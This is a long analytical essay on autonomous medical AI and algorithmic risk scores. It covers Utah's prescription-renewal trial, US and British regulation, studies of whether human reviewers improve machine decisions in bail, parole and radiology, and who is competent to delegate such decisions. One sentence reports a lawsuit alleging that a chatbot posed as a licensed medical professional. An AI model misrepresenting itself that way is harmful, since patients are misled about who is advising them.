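John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards for practising medicine on its own. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, replies that the most likely side effects of its creams are redness, dryness and peeling. His company profits if the trial succeeds, but he is probably right that acne cream is a safer place to start than heart drugs. For the same reason, success with acne would provide little evidence about whether an AI should prescribe heart drugs.

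### Washington and the states

Officials in the Trump administration want AI to do far more than renew prescriptions. Amy Gleason, an adviser to the health secretary, said they were working on a way to regulate independent AI doctors, according to The Spokesman-Review. She compared the effort to the decades of testing that brought self-driving cars onto city streets. The administration plans to award more than $50 million for conversational AI that can care for people with heart disease. It has also created a faster route through the FDA for digital health tools, including chatbots. Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare and Medicaid, said in March that officials were discussing AI agents for "every beneficiary" by the end of 2026.

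Several backers of these changes have money at stake. The Cicero Institute, a think tank, has drafted a model bill that would let other states run trials like Utah's. Its funder, the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, is also a main funder of Certuma, a startup that wants its chatbot to be the first independent AI physician with FDA approval. Certuma and Doctronic, which raised $65 million in a year, are both supporting the federal heart disease programme. Doctors have an interest too, since renewals and appointments are part of their work, but these interests don't make either side's arguments wrong.

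States differ in how they treat medical AI. Arizona and Texas, like Utah, are developing rules to speed up its use. New York lawmakers introduced a bill that compares clinical AI to someone practising medicine without a licence, and Zikry thinks it could make even basic medical guidance from an AI illegal. California requires providers to tell patients when AI is involved in their care. Pennsylvania is suing the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot posed as a licensed medical professional.

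Holland & Knight reports that about 40 states have passed laws on how far healthcare providers can use AI in treating patients. The two most far-reaching proposals were not yet law when the sources were published. New York's bill was before the legislature in April 2026, and the Cicero Institute planned to promote its proposal in state legislative sessions later that year.

### The British commission

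Britain has so far considered how to change the rules for everyone instead of suspending them for particular companies. On 10 September, its medicines regulator, the MHRA, published the recommendations of an independent commission, the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The commission's leaders, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, wrote that the people they heard from were debating how healthcare should use AI, not whether it should.

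The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% disagreed that current regulation was enough to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026), the commission recommends faster access to safe AI and continuous monitoring once it is in use. The commission found broad public support for medical AI, but only with strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about when AI is used. Monitoring would address problems that arise after approval, as developers update their software and hospitals use it on new patients and equipment. The recommendations do not themselves change the law, and the government has not yet responded.

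### When the alternative is no care

The strongest argument for autonomous medical AI is that many patients cannot see a doctor. Zikry writes that for most Americans the alternative to AI is nothing, rather than a trusted family doctor. In emergency departments he has treated people who had run out of an essential drug, and a diabetic who had waited months for a specialist. He now also works for Counsel Health, which uses AI to provide care, but the shortage he describes is real. The office's memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

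If he is right, a program can make more mistakes than a doctor and still do good. Suppose 1,000 people use a program to renew their blood pressure prescriptions, and it wrongly renews 10 that a doctor would have changed. If all 1,000 would otherwise have seen a doctor, the program has saved them time but put 10 at risk. But if 200 would otherwise have stopped taking the drug for months, it has probably prevented more harm than it caused.

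Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth in Utah. Everyone who uses Doctronic has already had a prescription from a clinician, so the trial cannot help people who have never had a diagnosis. Some users could have asked a pharmacist for an emergency refill or paid $39 for a video visit with one of Doctronic's own doctors. The company says many people come back to renew a second or third drug, but they may do so because the service is convenient rather than because they have no alternative.

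Supporters also cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Matt Pavelle, a founder of Doctronic, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that figure includes people who cannot afford the drug.

People without a doctor still search the internet, ask relatives or go to an emergency department, so a machine's diagnosis should often be compared with those alternatives rather than with no help at all. In the British experiment with volunteers, people with a chatbot did no better than those who used their usual sources. A chatbot can also be worse than no advice if it reassures someone who was about to call an ambulance. The argument that a machine is better than nothing is more convincing for retinal screening, because patients cannot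 examine their own retinas and many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, supports studies like Utah's because they will show which tasks AI can do safely. He also expects that people will at some point trust AI too much, and that some patients will probably die as a result. Accepting a less reliable program because rural patients have no doctor may also be unfair to them, since the state may then be under less pressure to find them one.

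Zikry himself does not think the shortage of doctors justifies weak rules. He wants independent evidence that a system is safe and effective before patients use it. He also wants compulsory security testing and a minimum federal standard. Utah launched Doctronic's program before there was such evidence, and the first published results came from the company's own doctors.

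## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

A human reviewer catches some of a machine's mistakes but also overrules it when it is right, and can introduce more errors than she corrects. Review works best when the reviewer is at least as accurate as the machine or has useful information that it lacks. Most rules keep a person in charge without requiring anyone to check whether either condition is met. Utah relies on doctors to stop bad prescriptions in the early stages of its trials, and Hawaii lets its parole board refuse parole to a low-risk prisoner for good cause, but the power to override a machine doesn't ensure that people will use it well.

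### How review can add errors

Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them wrong. A reviewer who checks every decision corrects 30% of the errors (150) but wrongly overrides 3% of the correct decisions (285), so the number of errors rises to 635. If the machine made many more errors, the same reviewer would reduce the total considerably.

| | Machine wrong in 5% of cases | Machine wrong in 20% of cases |
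|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 500 | 2,000 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 150 | 600 |
| Correct decisions she wrongly overrides | 285 | 240 |
| Errors after review | 635 | 1,640 |

Let $e$ be the machine's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and $w$ the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if

$$c \times e > w \times (1-e)$$

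When the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, it makes 19 correct decisions for every error. To correct more errors than she introduces, a reviewer must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. This reviewer is only ten times as likely, so her overrides add errors overall. The required ratio rises as the machine improves.

If there are only two possible decisions, the condition requires more than half of her overrides to be right, but only 150 of the 435 are. A lower share can be acceptable when some errors are much worse than others. In Germany's PRAIM study, fewer than one in five of the women had cancer when the software's alerts changed radiologists' minds, but an unnecessary recall does far less harm than a missed tumour.

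Reviewers can trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A reviewer with severe automation bias never overrides the machine, so she leaves all 500 errors in place. Other reviewers ignore good advice and make the mistakes they would have made without the machine. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may reduce automation bias but lead them to ignore more good advice.

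### Kentucky and Virginia

Judges have mostly erred towards ignoring advice. In 2011 Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The economist Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly. Both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

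Kentucky's judges did respond to the form of the advice. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common for borderline defendants. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions behind them stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge if a released defendant commits a crime. A judge who follows advice for this reason is not checking whether it is right.

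In Virginia, judges see a risk score when they sentence people for some felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the score changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. According to an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

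Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. A defendant's age, marital status and employment all predicted departures towards leniency, while Black defendants got longer sentences than the recommendations implied. The racial pattern is worrying, but leniency because of age is harder to call a mistake, since a judge may know that young people reoffend more often and still think they deserve less punishment. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending was slightly higher.

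### How good are judges' overrides?

Overrides are easier to assess in bail cases where the law tells judges to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic US city with such a law. Judges there overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including about 12% of those to release a defendant and more than half of those to detain one.

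A judge might override the score because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. Angelova and colleagues separated this difference from poor prediction by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. As in Kleinberg's bail study, the near-random assignment of cases to judges let them estimate the missing outcomes of detained defendants.

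On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The good judges were much less likely than the rest to have worked in law enforcement, but they had no more experience and did not override more often. They also seemed to make better use of facts that the score left out. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from court staff that a defendant might be dangerous. They became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence. In a survey, they said demographic factors such as race mattered more to them, while the good judges emphasised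 mental health, drug use and money.

These judges had little opportunity to learn what the score had missed. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link. A parole hearing can reveal much more, except in states where the board decides from files. The method would not work for most parole boards, because a board may refuse parole to a low-risk murderer as punishment. Angelova and colleagues make the same point about sentencing.

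Public pressure doesn't seem to improve overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Missed court dates and arrests hardly changed.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested its risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in a randomized trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In half of first court appearances, the commissioner deciding the case received a PSA report that included a bail recommendation. Commissioners could require cash bail or release the person on a signature, with no payment.

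*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 early cases, about 40% of the trial. The PSA produced a recommendation for every case, so the researchers could compare it with the commissioner's decision even when the commissioner had not seen it.

| | Commissioner did not see the PSA | Commissioner saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 70% | 76% |
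| Required cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Required no cash bail when the PSA recommended none | 85% | 89% |

Commissioners agreed with the PSA in 76% of cases when they saw it, but they would have agreed in 70% of cases without seeing it (first column), so the 76% rate alone doesn't show that they deferred to it. The same caution applies to agreement rates from other systems, including the 91% agreement between doctors and Utah's prescription program, because those doctors saw the AI's recommendation before giving their own view.

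Seeing the PSA did not make the commissioners' decisions more accurate. When they overrode it, their decisions were no better than those they made without seeing it. But following the PSA in every case would probably have been worse, because it would have required cash bail from more people who posed no problem. The commissioners therefore prevented some unnecessary bail by rejecting its advice. The open-source LLM Llama 3, given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the commissioners.

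Giving commissioners the PSA score did not improve the final results. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that 28% of people whose commissioner had the score were arrested again before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either. The researchers suggest two reasons. The PSA may have been poor at identifying risky defendants in Dane County, and bail decisions may have had little effect on what defendants did. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision, in which case even a perfect score and a perfect commissioner could have made little difference.

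Overrides helped in Dane County and did harm in the mid-Atlantic city, probably in large part because Dane County's score was weak and the city's was good. The city had developed its score from local cases and updated it several times, and it predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more sophisticated algorithm.

Other evidence on the effect of advice is mixed. Forecasts left the Pennsylvania parole board's release rate about the same, but Berk found signs that they changed which prisoners it released, and fewer parolees were arrested afterwards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a laboratory study in which participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. A review of 22 studies of real courts found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign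 that judges rely too heavily on risk scores.

### An experiment with mock parole decisions

Explaining a machine's biases to reviewers might help them notice its mistakes. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 people in the United States, recruited through the website Prolific. Half were Black and half white, half were women, and their average age was 37. None took part as a judge or parole board member.

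Each participant decided whether to parole people described in short profiles adapted from the COMPAS data. They made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, to grant or deny parole, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was. The researchers had invented the AI. They arranged for its advice to be right exactly half the time and generated the charts with random numbers.

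Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. Their decisions matched the AI's advice in 59% of cases without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advice seems to have had some influence, because it was no better than a coin toss and people who ignored it would have matched it only about half the time.

Daish and colleagues report that the charts made decisions fairer, but the improvement is about what one would expect from giving people more cases. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white applicants fell from 27 percentage points when participants decided alone to 17 with the AI and 11 with the charts. The gap counts as positive whichever group it favours, so chance alone produces a large one when someone makes few decisions. A participant with no racial bias and 60% accuracy would have an average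 gap of about 28 points over eight decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the number of decisions would not distort the results, but the pattern is too close to chance to support their claim about fairness. Participants also found the system harder to use when it included the charts.

### Doctors who ignored good advice

Doctors have also gained little from machines that outperformed them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave a random half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Those with GPT-4 scored barely higher on written cases than those without it, and well below GPT-4 alone. Part of the problem may have been that the doctors had no training in how to question GPT-4, whereas the researchers wrote a careful prompt when they tested it alone.

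Later experiments had better results. Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors cases about managing patients rather than diagnosing them. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 43%, compared with 36% for those without it, and took about two minutes longer per case. Their scores were about the same as GPT-4's alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians and an LLM diagnose a case separately, after which the LLM listed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the LLM's assessment before giving their own and 82% if they saw it afterwards, compared with 75% for those using ordinary resources. The LLM alone scored 90%. A well-designed system can therefore get doctors to use good advice, but neither experiment found that doctors improved on the LLM's own answers.

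In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an AI was more accurate than most radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but showing them its predictions did not make their decisions more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment, even though both were based on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have a radiologist use the AI's help.

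Doctors also depart from simpler advice, such as treatment guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines. But ignoring advice is sometimes correct. Most alerts from Epic's original sepsis model were false alarms, so a nurse who stopped responding to them would usually have been right.

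### Doctors who deferred to wrong advice

Mammography provides some of the clearest evidence of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggestion supposedly made by an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

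| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half the cases where the supposed AI was wrong. Only five of the 27 radiologists were in that group, so the size of their advantage over the others is uncertain.

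AI training does not prevent automation bias. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of such training. Half received correct advice from an LLM on every case and scored 85% on average. The others received advice with deliberate errors on three cases and averaged 73%, even though they were free to ignore the advice and use other sources.

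These experiments may exaggerate the problem, because nobody's life depended on the answers. They could also understate it, since a radiologist in a screening programme might work for weeks before the machine misses a cancer, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

Judges neglect advice, while radiologists follow it even when it is wrong. This may be because judges usually have a firm opinion about a defendant's record, whereas a faint shadow on a scan leaves a radiologist unsure. Judges also have reasons for their decisions that aren't included in the score. But the experiments differ in too many ways to establish the cause. Agarwal's radiologists also neglected good advice, and the same doctor may neglect good advice in one case and follow wrong advice in another.

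### When a pair beats the better partner

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Hospitals and parole boards often report only the comparison with people alone, so the combination looks successful even when the AI would have done better by itself.

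People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In one task, identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In another, detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust a machine that does it.

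Human-AI pairs did worse on decisions than on creative tasks such as writing. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference on average.

These are averages over many tasks, and most of the experiments used AI from before mid-2023. A pair can still beat a stronger machine if the person contributes different information. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient may know that the scan is from before an operation. In the formula, this means she corrects more of the machine's errors without overriding more of its correct decisions. If she has only the same scan as the machine, she has to be better at reading it.

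### Green's critique of oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some ban fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may override the machine, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all of them rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways that the evidence suggests they cannot. In his earlier experiment with Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score made better predictions than people who did not, but worse predictions than the score alone.

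Green's more serious charge is that human oversight policies make flawed tools seem legitimate. An agency can answer complaints about a biased or inaccurate score by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. If the human can't correct the score, the agency has used the promise of oversight to dismiss a valid objection to the tool. The reviewer may also be blamed for the tool's errors. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would review this justification before the agency could go ahead.

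There is good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screen calls about suspected child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused their risk tool to show some wrong scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, probably because they had other information, including what the caller had told them.

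Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. A human can also slow a process down, take responsibility for it, or treat the people it affects with respect. Catherine Taylor would have needed a person to hear her even if human reviewers made more mistakes overall. A law that requires human review should specify which purpose the reviewer serves. A commissioner who spends five minutes on a case and never speaks to the defendant serves hardly any of these purposes.

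Green is right that a rule should not assume that review works. His demand for evidence before adoption is harder to meet, since some of the best evidence comes from using a tool on real cases. Dane County had to introduce the PSA for half of defendants to learn that it made no difference. Such a trial, if temporary, would be a reasonable compromise, provided that people outside the agency evaluated it and the agency had to stop using any tool that failed.

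### Making review work better

One remedy is for a second reader to judge each case without seeing the first result. Suppose a machine misses 10 of 100 cancers and a radiologist misses 20. Both will miss only about two of the same cancers if their misses are unrelated, but may miss as many as ten if the same cancers are hard for both to detect. A radiologist who sees the machine's "clear" result before looking at the scan is more likely to repeat its misses. An independent reading protects against this, but it takes as much work as a full examination. It also raises more false alarms if either reader can recall a patient, so screening programmes usually need some way to settle disagreements.

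A reviewer could instead check only the cases where the machine is uncertain. In the earlier example, the machine made 500 errors. If 400 of them are among its 2,000 least certain cases and the reviewer sees only these, she corrects 120 errors and wrongly overrides 48 correct decisions, so the total falls to 428. Checking every case raised it to 635. She does a fifth of the work, and the results improve because errors are more common in the cases she sees.

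Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested CoDoC, a more elaborate version of this, on past mammograms from Britain. The system learned when to accept the AI's reading and when to defer to doctors. Compared with Britain's usual double reading, it would have reduced false alarms by 25% and doctors' work by about two-thirds, without missing more cancers. But these results were calculated from old cases, and future patients may differ. The method also doesn't correct mistakes the machine makes with high confidence, like the 100 errors in the invented example that never reach the reviewer.

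A poor tool helps reviewers little, even if they see its advice only in the cases where it is most useful. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated when Dane County's commissioners should see the PSA to make the fewest mistakes about new arrests. Under the best rule, commissioners would see it only for a small group of defendants with several high scores, and their error rate would fall by just one percentage point.

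Auditing overrides would help address differences between reviewers. Using a method like that of Angelova and colleagues, a court could identify the judges whose overrides help and limit the discretion of the others. It could also study what the good judges notice and teach it to the rest, or add it to the score. But the method requires each judge to decide many cases, assigned at random. A five-member parole board that votes in panels would struggle to produce enough data. It would also never learn how the people it refused against the machine's advice would behave outside prison, unless they later left by another route.

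Hospitals can audit overrides more easily than parole boards can, because they can follow patients whichever way the doctor decides. But they need to audit agreements as well, because automation bias appears in the cases that a doctor fails to override. A hospital could do this by occasionally placing an old scan with a known tumour and a false "clear" from the machine among a doctor's cases. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. A parole board could test for deference by giving some members a file with the wrong score, as long as those votes did not decide whether a real prisoner went free.

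## Who is qualified to hand such a decision to a machine?

Anyone who hands over a decision needs the authority to do so and enough competence to judge the machine that will make it. Legislatures, parole boards and hospitals usually have the authority, but many depend on the developer for most of what they know about the machine. Patients can decide whether to follow a chatbot's advice, but they can do little to check how reliable it is.

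*When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) discusses the principle that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems," but the principle does not specify which humans. The legislators who make a risk score binding, for example, rarely build it, test it or have to live with its results.

### Authority and competence

Moor's distinction between the power to decide and the ability to decide also applies to the people who delegate. A statistician who has spent years testing a risk score may know exactly when it fails but cannot make a state use it, while a legislature can make the score binding even if none of its members could explain what it predicts.

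Moor proposed that whenever a computer makes decisions, people should ask what the nature of its competence is and how anyone has demonstrated it. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only listed the least senior fifth of the staff. The first question would reveal that managers had made the decision. Similarly, an official might claim that a computer found a prisoner unsuitable for parole when it had only estimated his chance of arrest. Moor thought people have a continuing duty to ask both questions, and he warned that economic incentives would discourage it.

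The philosopher Arthur Kuflik, in *Computers in control* (1999), asked when relying on a computer is a rational transfer of authority and when an irresponsible abdication. He thought it reasonable to defer to greater expertise, whether human or machine, but held that people who do so keep a "background-oversight" responsibility. They must periodically review whether the expert is still doing what they authorised, and withdraw its authority if not.

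Overriding a machine's individual decisions is different from ending the whole arrangement. An airline might sensibly forbid pilots to overrule an autopilot when the only benefit would be saving a little fuel, but let them take over if the plane is heading for a mountain. Kuflik argued that even where no override makes sense, someone must be able to review the whole arrangement and end it. He could therefore accept Moor's self-driving cars that nobody inside can override, as long as people could still take the cars off the road.

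Kuflik's condition is harder to meet in parole than in aviation. Anyone can see that a plane is about to hit a mountain, but a harmless man kept in prison because of a wrong score looks like any other prisoner. If a state doesn't compare its scores with what people later do, it cannot review its decision to delegate, even if it is free to reverse that decision at any time.

### What a delegator must know

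To answer Moor's questions and meet Kuflik's condition, a delegator should be able to state four things.

1. **The outcome the machine predicts.** "Risk" can mean arrest, conviction or return to prison. Health systems that wanted to find the sickest patients used software that predicted costs.
2. **The people on whom someone tested it.** A score that works for men leaving prison in one state may not work for women, or for men in another state.
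3. **Its error rates at the chosen threshold.** An AUC doesn't tell a parole board how many harmless prisoners it will refuse if it treats a score of 5 as high.
4. **How to take the decision back.** The delegator should know who can suspend the machine, what evidence would justify doing so, and who would then do the work.

Whoever delegates such a decision needs to know how well people make it, but not how a neural network works inside. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, a paper in *Minds and Machines*, argues that, except in special circumstances, nobody should use algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly "better than human" at making them. This standard seems too strict when a machine is only as good as doctors but reaches patients who have no doctor. It is also hard to apply to parole, because no board knows how many of the people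 it refused would have stayed out of trouble.

### Who can check what

| Delegator | Source of authority | What it can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Constitution and elections | What the designers built the tool to do; independent studies, if it orders them | Later changes to the tool |
| Parole board | Statute | What happens to the people it releases | What the people it refuses would have done |
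| Hospital | Control of its own equipment and procedures | Accuracy on its own patients | The developer's training data |
| Doctor | Licence and the patient's consent | Whether an answer fits the patient in front of her | The tool's overall error rates |
| Patient | The right to decide about her own body | Whether the advice agrees with other sources | Nearly everything else |

#### Legislatures

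A legislature is best placed to pass the test because it can pay for an independent study, call the developer to testify and require prisons to publish results for every level of risk. Louisiana's legislators could have asked the designers of the risk-scoring tool what they had built it for before making a low-risk score a condition of parole.

Taking the decision back is harder for a legislature than for a hospital, which can switch off a program the same day. A statute stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it. An expiry date would help, because the law would lapse unless members voted to renew it, ideally after seeing new evidence.

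#### Parole boards

A parole board can usually consider an algorithm's risk score, but if the law requires its members to use their own discretion, as Pennsylvania's does, they cannot hand that discretion over to the algorithm.

Most boards would also struggle to test a score on their own cases. Suppose a developer claims that 10% of low-risk prisoners will be arrested within a year, and a board releases 100 of them and sees 15 arrests. The developer may be wrong, but even if the true rate were 10%, there would be 15 or more arrests about 7% of the time by chance. A small state might need several years of releases to tell whether the claim is right, and the developer may have changed the score by then. Boards could partly solve this problem by pooling their data with states that use the same tool.

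#### Hospitals

A hospital can test a program by running it on its own patients for a few months without showing doctors the results, then comparing its answers with what the patients turned out to have. Many hospitals do not run such tests. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% said they had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to have done such testing.

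These are the hospitals' own reports, and "tested" could mean anything from a full study to a quick check. The differences between hospitals are still worrying, because a tool can do much worse on new patients, as Epic's sepsis model did. A poor rural hospital may have the most unusual patients and the fewest staff able to test the tool. It would do better to rely on a larger hospital's results for similar patients than on the seller's marketing material.

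#### Doctors

A doctor can notice that a diagnosis doesn't fit her patient, but she sees too few cases to measure a program's error rates. She has to rely on figures from someone else, and many doctors misread such figures.

In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. Because the disease is rare, the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 got it right. Manrai and colleagues asked 61 people at a Boston hospital much the same question in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014), and 14 answered correctly. The most common answer in both studies was 95%.

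A doctor who makes this mistake would treat a screening program's warning as near-certain proof of disease. Hospitals can largely prevent the mistake by printing next to the result how many patients with that result have the disease, such as "2 in 100".

Explanations of a model's individual answers offer limited protection against its errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw images showing that the model had relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, their accuracy was still 9 points below what they achieved alone, and the 2-point improvement could have been due to chance. Clinicians who cannot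 spot a faulty model from its explanations need someone else to test it first.

#### Patients

A patient who consults a chatbot is the least competent delegator by the four-part test. She doesn't know its error rates and may not know which version of the model she is using. She can ask for its sources or compare its advice with a health service's website, but in the British experiment, volunteers with chatbots did no better than the other volunteers.

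Her lack of competence doesn't by itself justify stopping her, because her authority over her own care doesn't depend on competence. Adults may ignore their doctors or follow a neighbour's advice without passing a test first. Her lack of competence is a reason to make regulators and the company that sells the chatbot responsible for testing it. Parents who ask a chatbot about a sick child are in a different position, because the law already limits the risks they may take for someone else.

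### A duty to check

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) made part of the competence test a legal duty. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The prison service assessed him with five tools, including a psychopathy checklist and scores for the risk of violent and sexual reoffending. The results influenced his security level, his requests for escorted leave and whether the service recommended parole.

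Developers had built and tested these tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert first complained about this in April 2000. The prison service admitted it knew of no research showing the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. It said it would get an independent opinion but never did.

Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners as accurate as possible. The government argued that this meant keeping good records, and that a risk score could predict well or badly but could not be "accurate". Seven of the nine judges disagreed. The government had defended the scores as objective and scientific, and the majority thought this made it more important to check them. The other two judges thought the service only had to record the scores correctly.

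The ruling matters most for what it requires a prisoner to prove. A lower court had required Ewert to show that the tools probably gave false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he only had to show that the service had not taken reasonable steps, though in practice he might need some reason to doubt the tools. This seems right, since a prisoner cannot carry out a validation study, while the service has the records and the researchers. To keep using the tools, the service at least had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used them or stop using them.

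The Court did not say how accurate a tool must be. Ewert's constitutional claims failed because his own expert could not say whether the bias was small or serious. The ruling did not overturn any decision about him, and it rests on a Canadian statute, so prisons in other countries have the same duty only if their own law creates it.

Wisconsin's highest court had been less demanding two years earlier. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), it let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It also required a written warning to judges that the developer kept the weights secret and that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population. A warning like this leaves the problem to a judge who cannot test the tool, whereas the Canadian ruling makes it the responsibility of the agency, which can.

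### Handing public power to a company

COMPAS is a commercial product, which raises a question about authority as well as competence. US constitutional law limits how far government can hand its powers to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for the whole industry. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court allowed a private company to help calculate what telecoms firms must pay into a public fund, because a federal agency still made the final decision.

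A parole board that only considers a company's score probably does not cross this line. The harder case would be a statute that made a commercial score binding and let the company revise it. The company could then change who may apply for parole by moving the boundary between "low" and "moderate", without any official voting on the change. A state could avoid this by approving each version before it takes effect. Louisiana's score came from researchers at a public university, so it does not raise the problem in this form.

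### When a score counts as the decision

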